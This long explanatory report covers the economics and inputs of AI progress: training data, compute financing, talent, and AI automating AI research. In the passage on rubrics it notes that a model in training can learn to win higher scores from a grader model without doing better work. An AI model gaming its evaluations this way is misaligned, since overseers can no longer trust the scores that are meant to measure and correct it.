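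Developers also use synthetic data, which is text that a model generates. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compares over 1,000 models trained on different mixtures of text. With large amounts of data, models reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster when a third of the text was rewritten web pages than when all of it was original pages. Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on the originals, and training on generated textbooks alone was worse. Rewritten text led to no sign of model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when models learn from other models' output, but textbooks led to some. The study tested only one round of training, whereas the greatest worry is about many rounds.

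Rewriting each document many times brings diminishing returns. In Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, 32 rewrites of every document helped as much as about 48% more real text would have, and the gain had nearly levelled off. Greatly lengthening each document by inserting generated explanations raised the gain to 80%. However, the added text came from a version of Meta's Llama 3, a family of models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 75,000 times the 200 million in the experiment. The researchers give reasons to think that the gain does not come only from this outside knowledge, but they did not test this by training a generator from scratch.

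*It's All Training* (2026) has the same limitation. Its models were trained entirely on synthetic text based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles, and achieved high factual precision with 10 to 140 times fewer training tokens than comparable models. But a leading AI model supplied some of the examples behind that text, and the models did much worse on tests of broad web knowledge. Microsoft AI (2026) chose not to train MAI-Thinking-1 to imitate other models because it considers copied abilities harder to steer.

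Filtering, or discarding poor text, has worked very well so far. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, while better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Large models may gain less, because they can learn from good text even when it is mixed with poor text.

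With enough compute, filtering training data can hurt performance. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of the web with five filtered versions. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually performed best when trained on the unfiltered sample. The researchers predict that training on an entire 240-trillion-token web archive could work better than training on a version cleaned with one standard filter at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about a thousand times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra, so filtering should remain useful for some time.

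### Tasks that a computer can check

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model produces its own training material. It attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Suitable fields include mathematics, where software can check proofs, and programming, where tests can check code, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The method can improve a model a great deal without better pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same prediction error after pretraining but capability scores of 127 and 149, and it attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

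AI improves faster in fields where a program can check its answers, because feedback is cheap and quick. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. A program can check all 1,000 for very little money and find the correct one. An expert who charges $100 an hour and needs half an hour per attempt would charge $50,000 to do the same. In some fields, even experts have to wait for results. A company may not know for months whether a marketing campaign worked, and the campaign's effect is hard to judge because sales also depend on prices and competitors.

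For work without an automatic check, developers write rubrics, which break quality into specific criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research in which rubrics combined with automatic checks worked better than either alone. But another model often applies the rubric, and the model in training can learn to get higher scores from it without doing better work. Automatic checks have a milder form of this weakness, since a program can pass poorly written tests without being correct. These differences probably help explain why METR found judgement lagging behind skills that a computer can grade.

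Practice tasks are also expensive to make. Developers collected most public text without paying for it, but somebody has to design each practice task. Companies sell developers imitation websites on which agents practise ordering food or booking a ride. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, puts the price at about $20,000 per site and says that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Anthropic has considered spending more than $1 billion on practice environments within a year, according to a September 2025 report in The Information cited by Barber and Denain.

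Records of agents at work may eventually become cheaper because customers produce them by using the product. A record shows what an agent saw, what it did and what happened next. It is most useful when it also shows whether the job succeeded, but customers do not always report that.

### Why robots have no internet to learn from

People wrote the text on the internet for one another, and AI developers later collected it. A person typing 40 words a minute would need about five billion hours to type the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. Nobody has kept a comparable record of physical work. A cook, for example, leaves recipes and perhaps some videos, but no measurements of how hard each finger pressed.

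Recording such data specifically for training is slow. DROID, an open dataset that a group of universities and companies released in 2024, contains about 350 hours of robot arms handling objects. Fifty people took a year to collect it. Even the 65,000 hours that Agility's Digit robots have worked amount to about one 77,000th of the typing time, and much of that work repeats the same few movements. Nobody knows how many hours a general-purpose robot would need, so the comparison shows only how much free material language models started with.

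| Source | Volume | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operation, with a person guiding the robot | one hour of data per hour of work | perhaps $50 an hour for wages and equipment | cost rises with every hour |
| Simulation | almost unlimited | computing and engineering | friction and soft objects are hard to imitate |
| Online video | equivalent to about 1,350 trillion tokens | cheap to collect, expensive to process | no record of forces or motor commands |
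| Fleets in use | grows with every machine | customers pay part of it | the machines must first be good enough to use |

At an assumed $50 an hour, five billion hours of remote operation would cost $250 billion. Developers therefore have good reason to combine data sources, for example by teaching robots general movement with video and simulation and using remote operation for the details.

Autonomous driving has progressed further partly because cars were useful before they could drive themselves. A company can put cameras on an ordinary car and record a human driver, who mainly steers, accelerates and brakes. If Waymo's cars averaged 15 miles an hour, their 271 million driverless miles alone gave them about 18 million hours of experience. A humanoid robot has far more joints to control, and few customers will pay for one that cannot yet do a job.

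### What copyright adds to the price

American law allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, as "fair use", but courts have not settled whether AI training qualifies. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on training with books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that the training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Meta won *Kadrey v. Meta* largely because the authors who sued had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that each decision depended on its own facts.

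Anthropic settled the claims over its library of pirated books for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement was approved in July 2026. If a book has 100,000 tokens, 10 trillion tokens at that price would cost $300 billion. But the payment was for piracy, and the same judge had allowed Anthropic to buy printed books and scan them. At $20 a copy, half a million books would have cost $10 million.

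The first American appeals court to consider AI training and fair use ruled against the developer. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters' victory over Ross Intelligence, a startup that used material derived from the notes in Thomson Reuters' legal database to build its own search tool (Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*).

Mills interprets the decision as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's reasoning also threatens chatbot makers. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case. The narrower interpretation is safer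 for now, because Ross had built a direct competitor to the product it learned from.

If the broader interpretation prevails, every licensing deal will make free use harder to defend, because the deal is evidence that a market exists. In 2025, for example, The New York Times agreed to license its journalism to Amazon, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year.

The largest developers can afford these sums. Anthropic's settlement was a tenth of the $15 billion a year it may pay to rent xAI's data centres. A university laboratory or small company could not pay on that scale and would have to rely more on open collections such as Common Corpus.

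## Capital: who pays for the build-out and what would repay it

Five American companies expect to spend up to $828 billion on capital investments in 2026, much of it on data centres and chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). They pay for this equipment up front and use it for years, so the spending makes sense only if customers pay enough for AI before the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete.

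*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) shows that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have all raised their spending plans since January. Microsoft trimmed its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

| Company | Plan for 2026 as of January ($ billion) | Plan as of October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175 to 185 | 195 to 205 |
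| Microsoft | over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115 to 135 | 135 to 145 |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | | up to 88 |

### Where the money comes from

Households and businesses pay developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI to use AI. The developers use this revenue, along with money from investors, to rent computing from cloud providers. The cloud providers buy chips, build data centres and pay for electricity. Newer firms called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, specialise in renting out AI chips and rely far more on debt than the technology giants do.

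The big technology companies used to pay for their investments with profits from advertising, software and online shopping. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) calculates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle made more than $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, over four times the roughly $97 billion they spent in 2020. In 2026 their spending should exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. Of the five companies in the table, only Microsoft took in more cash in the third quarter than it spent on operations and investment.

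Companies borrow to cover much of the gap. Morgan Stanley expects companies worldwide to issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026). Axios's *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking* (Mills, 2026) puts debt's share of AI investment at a third, but it links to a Goldman Sachs forecast for 2027, so the share in 2026 may be lower.

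Some of this debt stays off technology companies' balance sheets. Meta is providing 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas. Other investors and lenders are providing the rest, and Meta will pay rent starting in 2028 and 2029. Augment Pulse, a newsletter, describes a plan to raise about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would help protect the main lenders against a fall in the chips' resale value.

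Van Nieuwerburgh argues that such arrangements change who bears the risk without eliminating it. Suppose a separate company borrows $8 billion towards a $10 billion data centre. If the tenant leaves and the site loses a quarter of its value, the owners lose their entire $2 billion and the lenders lose $500 million. A technology company that had paid cash would have borne the whole $2.5 billion loss itself.

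Technology companies have also signed contracts to pay far more in future years. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), an AI-written Chinese news item. Fitzgerald's figures confirm the largest part of that total, Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that have not started. Adding up commitments across the industry would count some money twice, because the money a developer has promised for renting computing often pays for the chips a cloud provider has promised to buy.

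### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, which required it to publish its finances. Its revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Between the second and third quarters, operating expenses rose faster than revenue, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and a $974 million operating profit became a $567 million loss.

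Anthropic mainly blames computing that it bought on short-term contracts, which costs much more than computing under its multi-year deals. But the quarter's expenses also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The effect of the computing costs is clearer in its adjusted profit margin, which fell from 19% to 15%. That margin excludes the donation charges and share-based pay.

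The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it involved no cash. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Mills reports that Anthropic's free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and capital spending, turned positive in the same quarter.

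To replace the expensive short-term computing, Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of this is due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is slightly more than a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter pace. It can pay because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and then raised a record $81.3 billion in its share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

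Paying the other $825 billion depends on growth. If it fell due evenly over the following ten years, Anthropic would owe about $83 billion a year, more than its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. Its stated commitments leave out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

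Long contracts cost less per year but are riskier. Suppose a year of capacity costs $10 billion under a five-year contract and $15 billion when bought one year at a time. A company that needs the capacity for all five years saves $25 billion by signing the long contract. If demand collapses after two years, the company ends up paying $20 billion more than if it had bought year by year.

### What one gigawatt has to earn

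Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion. Five such campuses, totaling one gigawatt, would cost $41 billion: $28 billion for computers and networks, $11 billion for buildings and $2 billion for power infrastructure.

Other estimates differ, partly because they assume different chips and memory prices. In June 2026 the brokerage Bernstein estimated that a gigawatt of capacity using Nvidia's next generation of chips would cost $47.3 billion, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. By October its estimates for several kinds of chip ranged from $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, with Nvidia's the highest, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). Nvidia's own estimate in 2025 was $50 billion to $60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

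If an investment costs K, lasts n years and must earn a yearly return r, the equal yearly payment that repays it is

K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

The table assumes a 10% return for lenders and shareholders combined. It writes off computers over five years, and buildings and power infrastructure over fifteen. It uses Epoch AI's average American industrial electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and assumes that the site draws 70% of its maximum power on average.

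| Item | Up-front cost | Yearly write-off | Average yearly interest and profit | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and networks | $28 billion | $5.6 billion | $1.8 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Buildings and power infrastructure | $13 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Electricity | | | | $0.5 billion |
| Total | $41 billion | $6.5 billion | $2.6 billion | $9.6 billion |

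The gigawatt therefore has to generate about $9.6 billion in revenue a year. Epoch AI's own model gives $8.5 billion for a gigawatt of computing equipment. That model assumes an earlier generation of Nvidia chips and includes maintenance, staff and taxes. Neither figure includes the cost of researchers and other staff at the AI developer that rents the site. If Anthropic had no other costs, its revenue at the third-quarter pace would pay for about seven gigawatts.

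The answer depends most on how long the chips stay useful. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus has room for about 421,000 AI processors per gigawatt, so the yearly sum can also be given as a price per processor-hour. That price depends on how much of the available time the owner can sell.

| Useful life of chips | Yearly revenue needed, 70% sold | Price per hour, 90% sold | Price per hour, 70% sold | Price per hour, 50% sold |
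|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13.5 billion | $4.10 | $5.22 | $7.23 |
| 5 years | $9.6 billion | $2.94 | $3.72 | $5.13 |
| 7 years | $8.0 billion | $2.44 | $3.09 | $4.24 |

Leaving a chip idle saves its owner only a little electricity, so the owner has to recover nearly the whole cost from the hours that are sold. Alphabet assumes that its servers and network equipment generally last six years. If competitors' newer chips make them uneconomic after three, the company will have overstated its profits in the early years.

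Assuming equal yearly payments is also optimistic, because chips usually earn less as they age. If the income from these chips fell 20% a year, the gigawatt would need to bring in about $12.8 billion in its first year and $6.5 billion in its fifth. Most of the return would have to come early, so a delay in opening the site or finding customers would do more damage than it would with equal payments.

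At a required return of 16%, the gigawatt would need $11.4 billion a year, 19% more. A neocloud that has to finance itself at such rates can lose money on a site that would be profitable for Microsoft.

### How the investment loop can reverse

Investors pay for compute because they expect better AI to bring in more revenue. They can fund the loop between capability and compute for years on that expectation alone, but eventually the money has to come from customers.

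Investment can fall while revenue is still growing. Suppose a developer needs one gigawatt for every $10 billion of yearly revenue. When its revenue rises from $50 billion to $100 billion, it needs five more gigawatts. If revenue then rises to $130 billion, it needs only three more. Revenue has grown 30%, but purchases of new capacity have dropped 40%. A chipmaker that expanded because it expected orders to keep growing now has idle factories.

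Anthropic's revenue rose by about $7 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third. Some of the slowdown may come from a shortage of computing capacity. Anthropic also said price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the two quarters. But if growth kept slowing because customers wanted less, Anthropic's suppliers would be affected before its own revenue fell.

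Lenders can speed up the reversal. When they demand higher interest, each gigawatt has to earn more, and developers cancel the weakest projects. Chip orders then fall, chip companies' shares lose value, and investors become less willing to fund the next project. Companies worldwide issued $23 billion of AI-related debt in September 2026, down from $113 billion in June, according to Mills. One month doesn't establish a trend, but JPMorgan's chief executive confirmed that the bank was tightening credit.

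Suppliers spread the risk when they finance their own customers. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio campus built for OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips, and has agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity through 2032. Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing, invested $8 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes from 2023 to 2025. It also offers Anthropic credit that becomes available as Amazon delivers the computing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

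If a chipmaker lends a customer $10 billion to buy chips that cost $4 billion to make, it reports $10 billion of sales and $6 billion of profit, although no outside money has come in. If the customer fails, the chipmaker loses both the loan and a buyer. Other lenders may also have trusted the customer more because the chipmaker backed it. The deal works well if the customer uses the chips to earn money from people outside the deal, so a developer's sales to ordinary businesses and consumers are better evidence of demand than its contracts with suppliers.

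### The bubble dispute

The strongest evidence of a bubble is the gap between planned spending and forecast revenue. The research firm Gartner expects AI providers to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn no more than $3.6 trillion from it. *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) reports Gartner's calculation that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue by 2030 to cover their investment, financing costs and a 12% return. Forecast revenue would cover at most about 42% of that.

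The end date probably exaggerates the shortfall. A chip installed in 2030 should earn most of its revenue later, and the building that houses it could last decades. Even with a longer horizon, the plans require enormous growth. Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers to complete 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032. At $9.6 billion per gigawatt, those sites would need nearly $1.8 trillion in revenue a year, about 26 times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic grew roughly twelvefold in the year to September, so growth on that scale is conceivable, but the whole industry would have to sustain it for years.

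Some borrowers are already in trouble. *CoreWeave Debt Hits $51B, Nasdaq Drops 2.1%* (Blake, 2026) reports that CoreWeave has $51 billion of debt and that the yield on its 2031 bonds reached 16% in October. Market prices implied a nearly 63% chance of default within five years, though such prices tend to overstate the chance because investors also want payment for bearing risk. CoreWeave's chief executive replied that its signed contracts more than cover its debts. About $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle data centre campus have also come under stress.

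Falling share prices are weaker evidence. Nvidia lost nearly $2 trillion of market value between October 6 and mid-November, but its long-serving chief executive, Jensen Huang, also resigned in that period, and Congress called on him to testify. Rising interest rates, caused partly by the Iran war, hurt other companies too.

The case for a shortage rests mainly on what buyers will pay now. Anthropic accepted expensive short-term contracts because it could not get enough cheaper computing. The Bloomberg column *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) says SpaceX is renting out capacity at "astronomical rates". Amazon believes its cloud business can grow more than 40% a year in both 2027 and 2028, though it has an interest in saying so while it defends its spending. Investors still back some AI companies readily. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their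 offer price on their first day of trading, while American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

Heavy use does not prove that customers will repay the investment. Meta has said that Muse, its personal agent, needs a lot of computing and will be profitable only once revenue has grown and running costs have fallen. Meta expects to cut those costs more than tenfold within a year. If other companies make similar gains and demand does not keep pace, the world will need fewer data centres than companies have planned.

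The two sides are largely arguing about different years. High prices in 2026 are good evidence that AI companies lack computing today, but little evidence about 2029 or 2030, when delayed projects and new chip factories could add supply all at once. Bryant notes that some experts think the current bottlenecks help the industry by keeping supply from overtaking demand. The companies most likely to fail are neoclouds and inexperienced developers that borrow at high rates without reliable tenants. Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030. Even with failures on that scale, AI use could grow rapidly and the strongest companies could make large profits.

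### What a crash would leave behind

Minevich compares the boom with the laying of optical fibre in the late 1990s. Many of the companies that financed the fibre collapsed, but the internet survived and other firms used the cables.

AI would leave behind fewer lasting assets. Of the $41 billion cost of a gigawatt of capacity, about $13 billion buys buildings and power infrastructure that could serve later generations of chips. The other $28 billion buys computers and networks that may be worth little after five years. A site with a working grid connection could be the most valuable part, since a new owner might otherwise wait years to be connected.

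A crash could make computing very cheap for a few years. A buyer who bought the gigawatt from a bankrupt owner at half its original cost would need only about $5.1 billion a year to earn the same return. Smaller companies and universities might then be able to afford compute that large technology companies had outbid them for. But once the chips became obsolete, the new owner would have to pay full price to replace them, and lenders who had lost heavily in the crash might refuse to finance the purchase. A crash would therefore make existing AI cheaper to use but slow the training of larger models.

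The losses would reach beyond AI companies because technology companies make up so much of the American stock market. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a downturn among these companies could spread through the wider economy. Pension savers could lose money, and businesses unconnected to AI could find it harder to borrow.

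## Talent: researchers, skilled trades and AI that does research

A company with enough money can hire specialists away from other employers within weeks, but training new ones takes years. AI depends on researchers and engineers to develop models, on electricians and technicians to build data centres and chip factories, and on staff in ordinary organisations to put the models to use.

The researcher figures in the table are estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The electrician figures come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

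| Group | Size or growth | Pay | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of leading AI developers | two- to threefold growth a year, 2023 to 2025 | researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training a model | often a doctorate, then years of work on large models |
| American electricians | about 819,000 jobs in 2024 | median of $62,350 a year | usually a four- or five-year apprenticeship |
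| Staff who fit AI into organisations | no separate official count | no separate official figure | weeks to learn a tool, far longer to redesign work around it |

### Why researchers are scarce

The leading developers' workforces are growing much faster than the supply of specialists. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites growth of about 23% a year in research and engineering staff across the sector, while OpenAI's total staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year. If the leading developers employed 10% of the sector's specialists and both rates continued, they would employ 35% two years later. Many of the new hires would have to come from universities and smaller companies.

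These researchers learn much of what they know through practice and seldom write it down. An experienced researcher may notice early that a training run is going wrong, or guess which improvement to a small model will also work in a large one. Companies keep much of the rest secret.

Beginners also need a lot of compute to learn these skills. Tadepalli describes researchers who retrained older models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depended on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, while those that helped equally at any scale contributed only 2.6. A student with a few chips could therefore have learned about the most valuable ideas of that decade without seeing them work.

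AI may be removing some of the jobs in which people used to learn their skills. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. If other developers do the same, they could be short of experienced researchers in a few years, unless AI has replaced those too.

Employers bid so much for researchers because one good idea can make a huge amount of equipment more productive. An idea that makes a $41 billion data centre 1% more productive is worth about as much as $410 million of extra capacity. In June 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed his account. A hundred such bonuses would cost about 7% of what Meta plans to invest in 2026. This bidding spreads tacit knowledge between companies but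 doesn't increase the total number of researchers.

Migration can add researchers to one country only by taking them from another. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new H-1B visas for skilled workers applying from abroad. Meta could easily afford that for a leading researcher, but the fee could stop a university laboratory from hiring one.

### Skilled trades and adoption staff

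Killian (2026) writes in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* that a lack of skilled workers could slow data centre construction despite billions of dollars of funding. In a 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, 92% of construction firms said they had trouble finding workers. The survey covered all kinds of construction, so it is only indirect evidence about data centres, and employers have an interest in reporting shortages.

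Training time is a better reason to expect trouble. An apprentice who starts now will qualify in 2030 or 2031. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of American electricians to grow 9% in the decade to 2034, while the capacity of the largest American AI sites recently tripled in 18 months.

Data centre builders can outbid most other employers because wages are a small part of their costs. If construction workers earn $4 billion of the $41 billion cost of a one-gigawatt site, a 30% pay rise would add $1.2 billion, or about 3%, to the total. Electricians who accept the higher pay leave other projects, such as housing, factories or the power lines that the data centre needs. The labour shortage may therefore delay other construction more than it delays AI.

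Chip factories need rarer skills. In 2023, TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory until 2025 because it could not find enough workers who knew how to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help.

Adoption staff are harder to count because most of them have other jobs. One might be a hospital manager who changes how patients book appointments, or an accountant who decides which of an AI's entries need checking. They can learn the software quickly, but they also need to know how their organisation works, which new recruits don't. Anthropic is an early example. By August 2026, AI agents there worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. According to Wilmers and colleagues, even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now build tools to monitor the agents, and hiring managers value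 judgement more than the ability to do technical work.

### How much research AI already does

AI could end the shortage of researchers by doing their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent in early 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had quadrupled their output. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

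Anthropic warns that both the eightfold and the fourfold figures probably overstate the gain. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, points out that by Amdahl's law, if coding took half of an engineer's time and each piece of code still needed as much other work as before, even instant coding would only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that engineers now write more code for each useful idea. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would have done before, such as 800 fixes in April that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

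AI does best when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and a 52-fold one by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold one. In a more open-ended project, AI agents tried to work out how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not work well on full-sized models.

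Evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when researchers had made poor choices, this does not show that Claude has better judgement than they do. In September the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic has also rated how automated 378 categories of this work are, but it published only totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

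Controlled measurements are scarce and out of date. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The trial came before agents that can work for hours, so it is weak evidence about today's tools. But the programmers believed that AI had made them faster, which is a reason to distrust self-reports. METR (2026) concluded in May that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. In METR's own survey that month, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

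METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at a developer so far. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. Using its main benchmark index, METR estimated a speedup of 1.9 times, but only 1.4 times when it included other developers' models.

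METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplied that speed by roughly 1.7. This gain from AI is far smaller than the eightfold rise in code and the fourfold rise in self-reported output, as one would expect if coding is only part of research.

The 80% is particularly uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that, in a private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall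 speed-up did exceed a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Whether AI researchers would run out of compute

Suppose a developer could run a million AI researchers without buying more chips. They would have far more ideas than the developer could test, because testing an idea usually means training a model. If research labour and compute for experiments are strong complements, the supply of chips would soon limit progress. If they are good substitutes, the AI researchers could design better experiments, choose among them more carefully and learn more from small ones, so progress could keep accelerating on the same hardware.

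The dispute is largely about whether the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour is above or below 1. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed it was exactly 1. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They show that with an elasticity below 1, progress could explode on fixed hardware only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that human researchers alone could set off the explosion. They find that implausible. With an elasticity above 1, an explosion is possible as long as new ideas do not become harder to find too quickly.

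They estimated the elasticity from how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and measured compute in two ways.

| Data used | Elasticity, counting operations | Elasticity, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
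| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two columns differ because the largest models kept growing. Suppose a developer has 100 times as much research compute as before, but its largest training run has also grown 100-fold. Compute has become cheap and plentiful if it is counted in operations, and the developer appears to have used it in place of staff. But the developer can run no more experiments nearly as large as its best model than it could before, and each one costs much more. It pays for them anyway instead of hiring more people, which suggests that researchers cannot replace them. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, so Whitfill and Wu interpret the negative estimates as roughly zero.

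Neither estimate is conclusive. Even the operations estimate falls slightly below 1 when compute prices are calculated differently. The experiments estimate has a more serious problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, which amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The estimate doesn't depend on the exact fraction, but it could be badly wrong if the fraction changed over time.

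Whether compute will be the bottleneck depends partly on how well small experiments predict what will happen in large models. The innovations that depended on scale suggest that small experiments can miss a lot, which favours the view that it will be. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that developers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed supply of chips, AI researchers might look for different methods and find them.

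That September 2026 paper, whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It instead estimates how much research productivity must rise with each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. The estimate is roughly 15%, about the gain Anthropic would have needed from switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, productivity would have needed to rise about ninefold. Anthropic's self-reported fourfold gain works out at 9% a point, and a twofold gain would be only about 4%.

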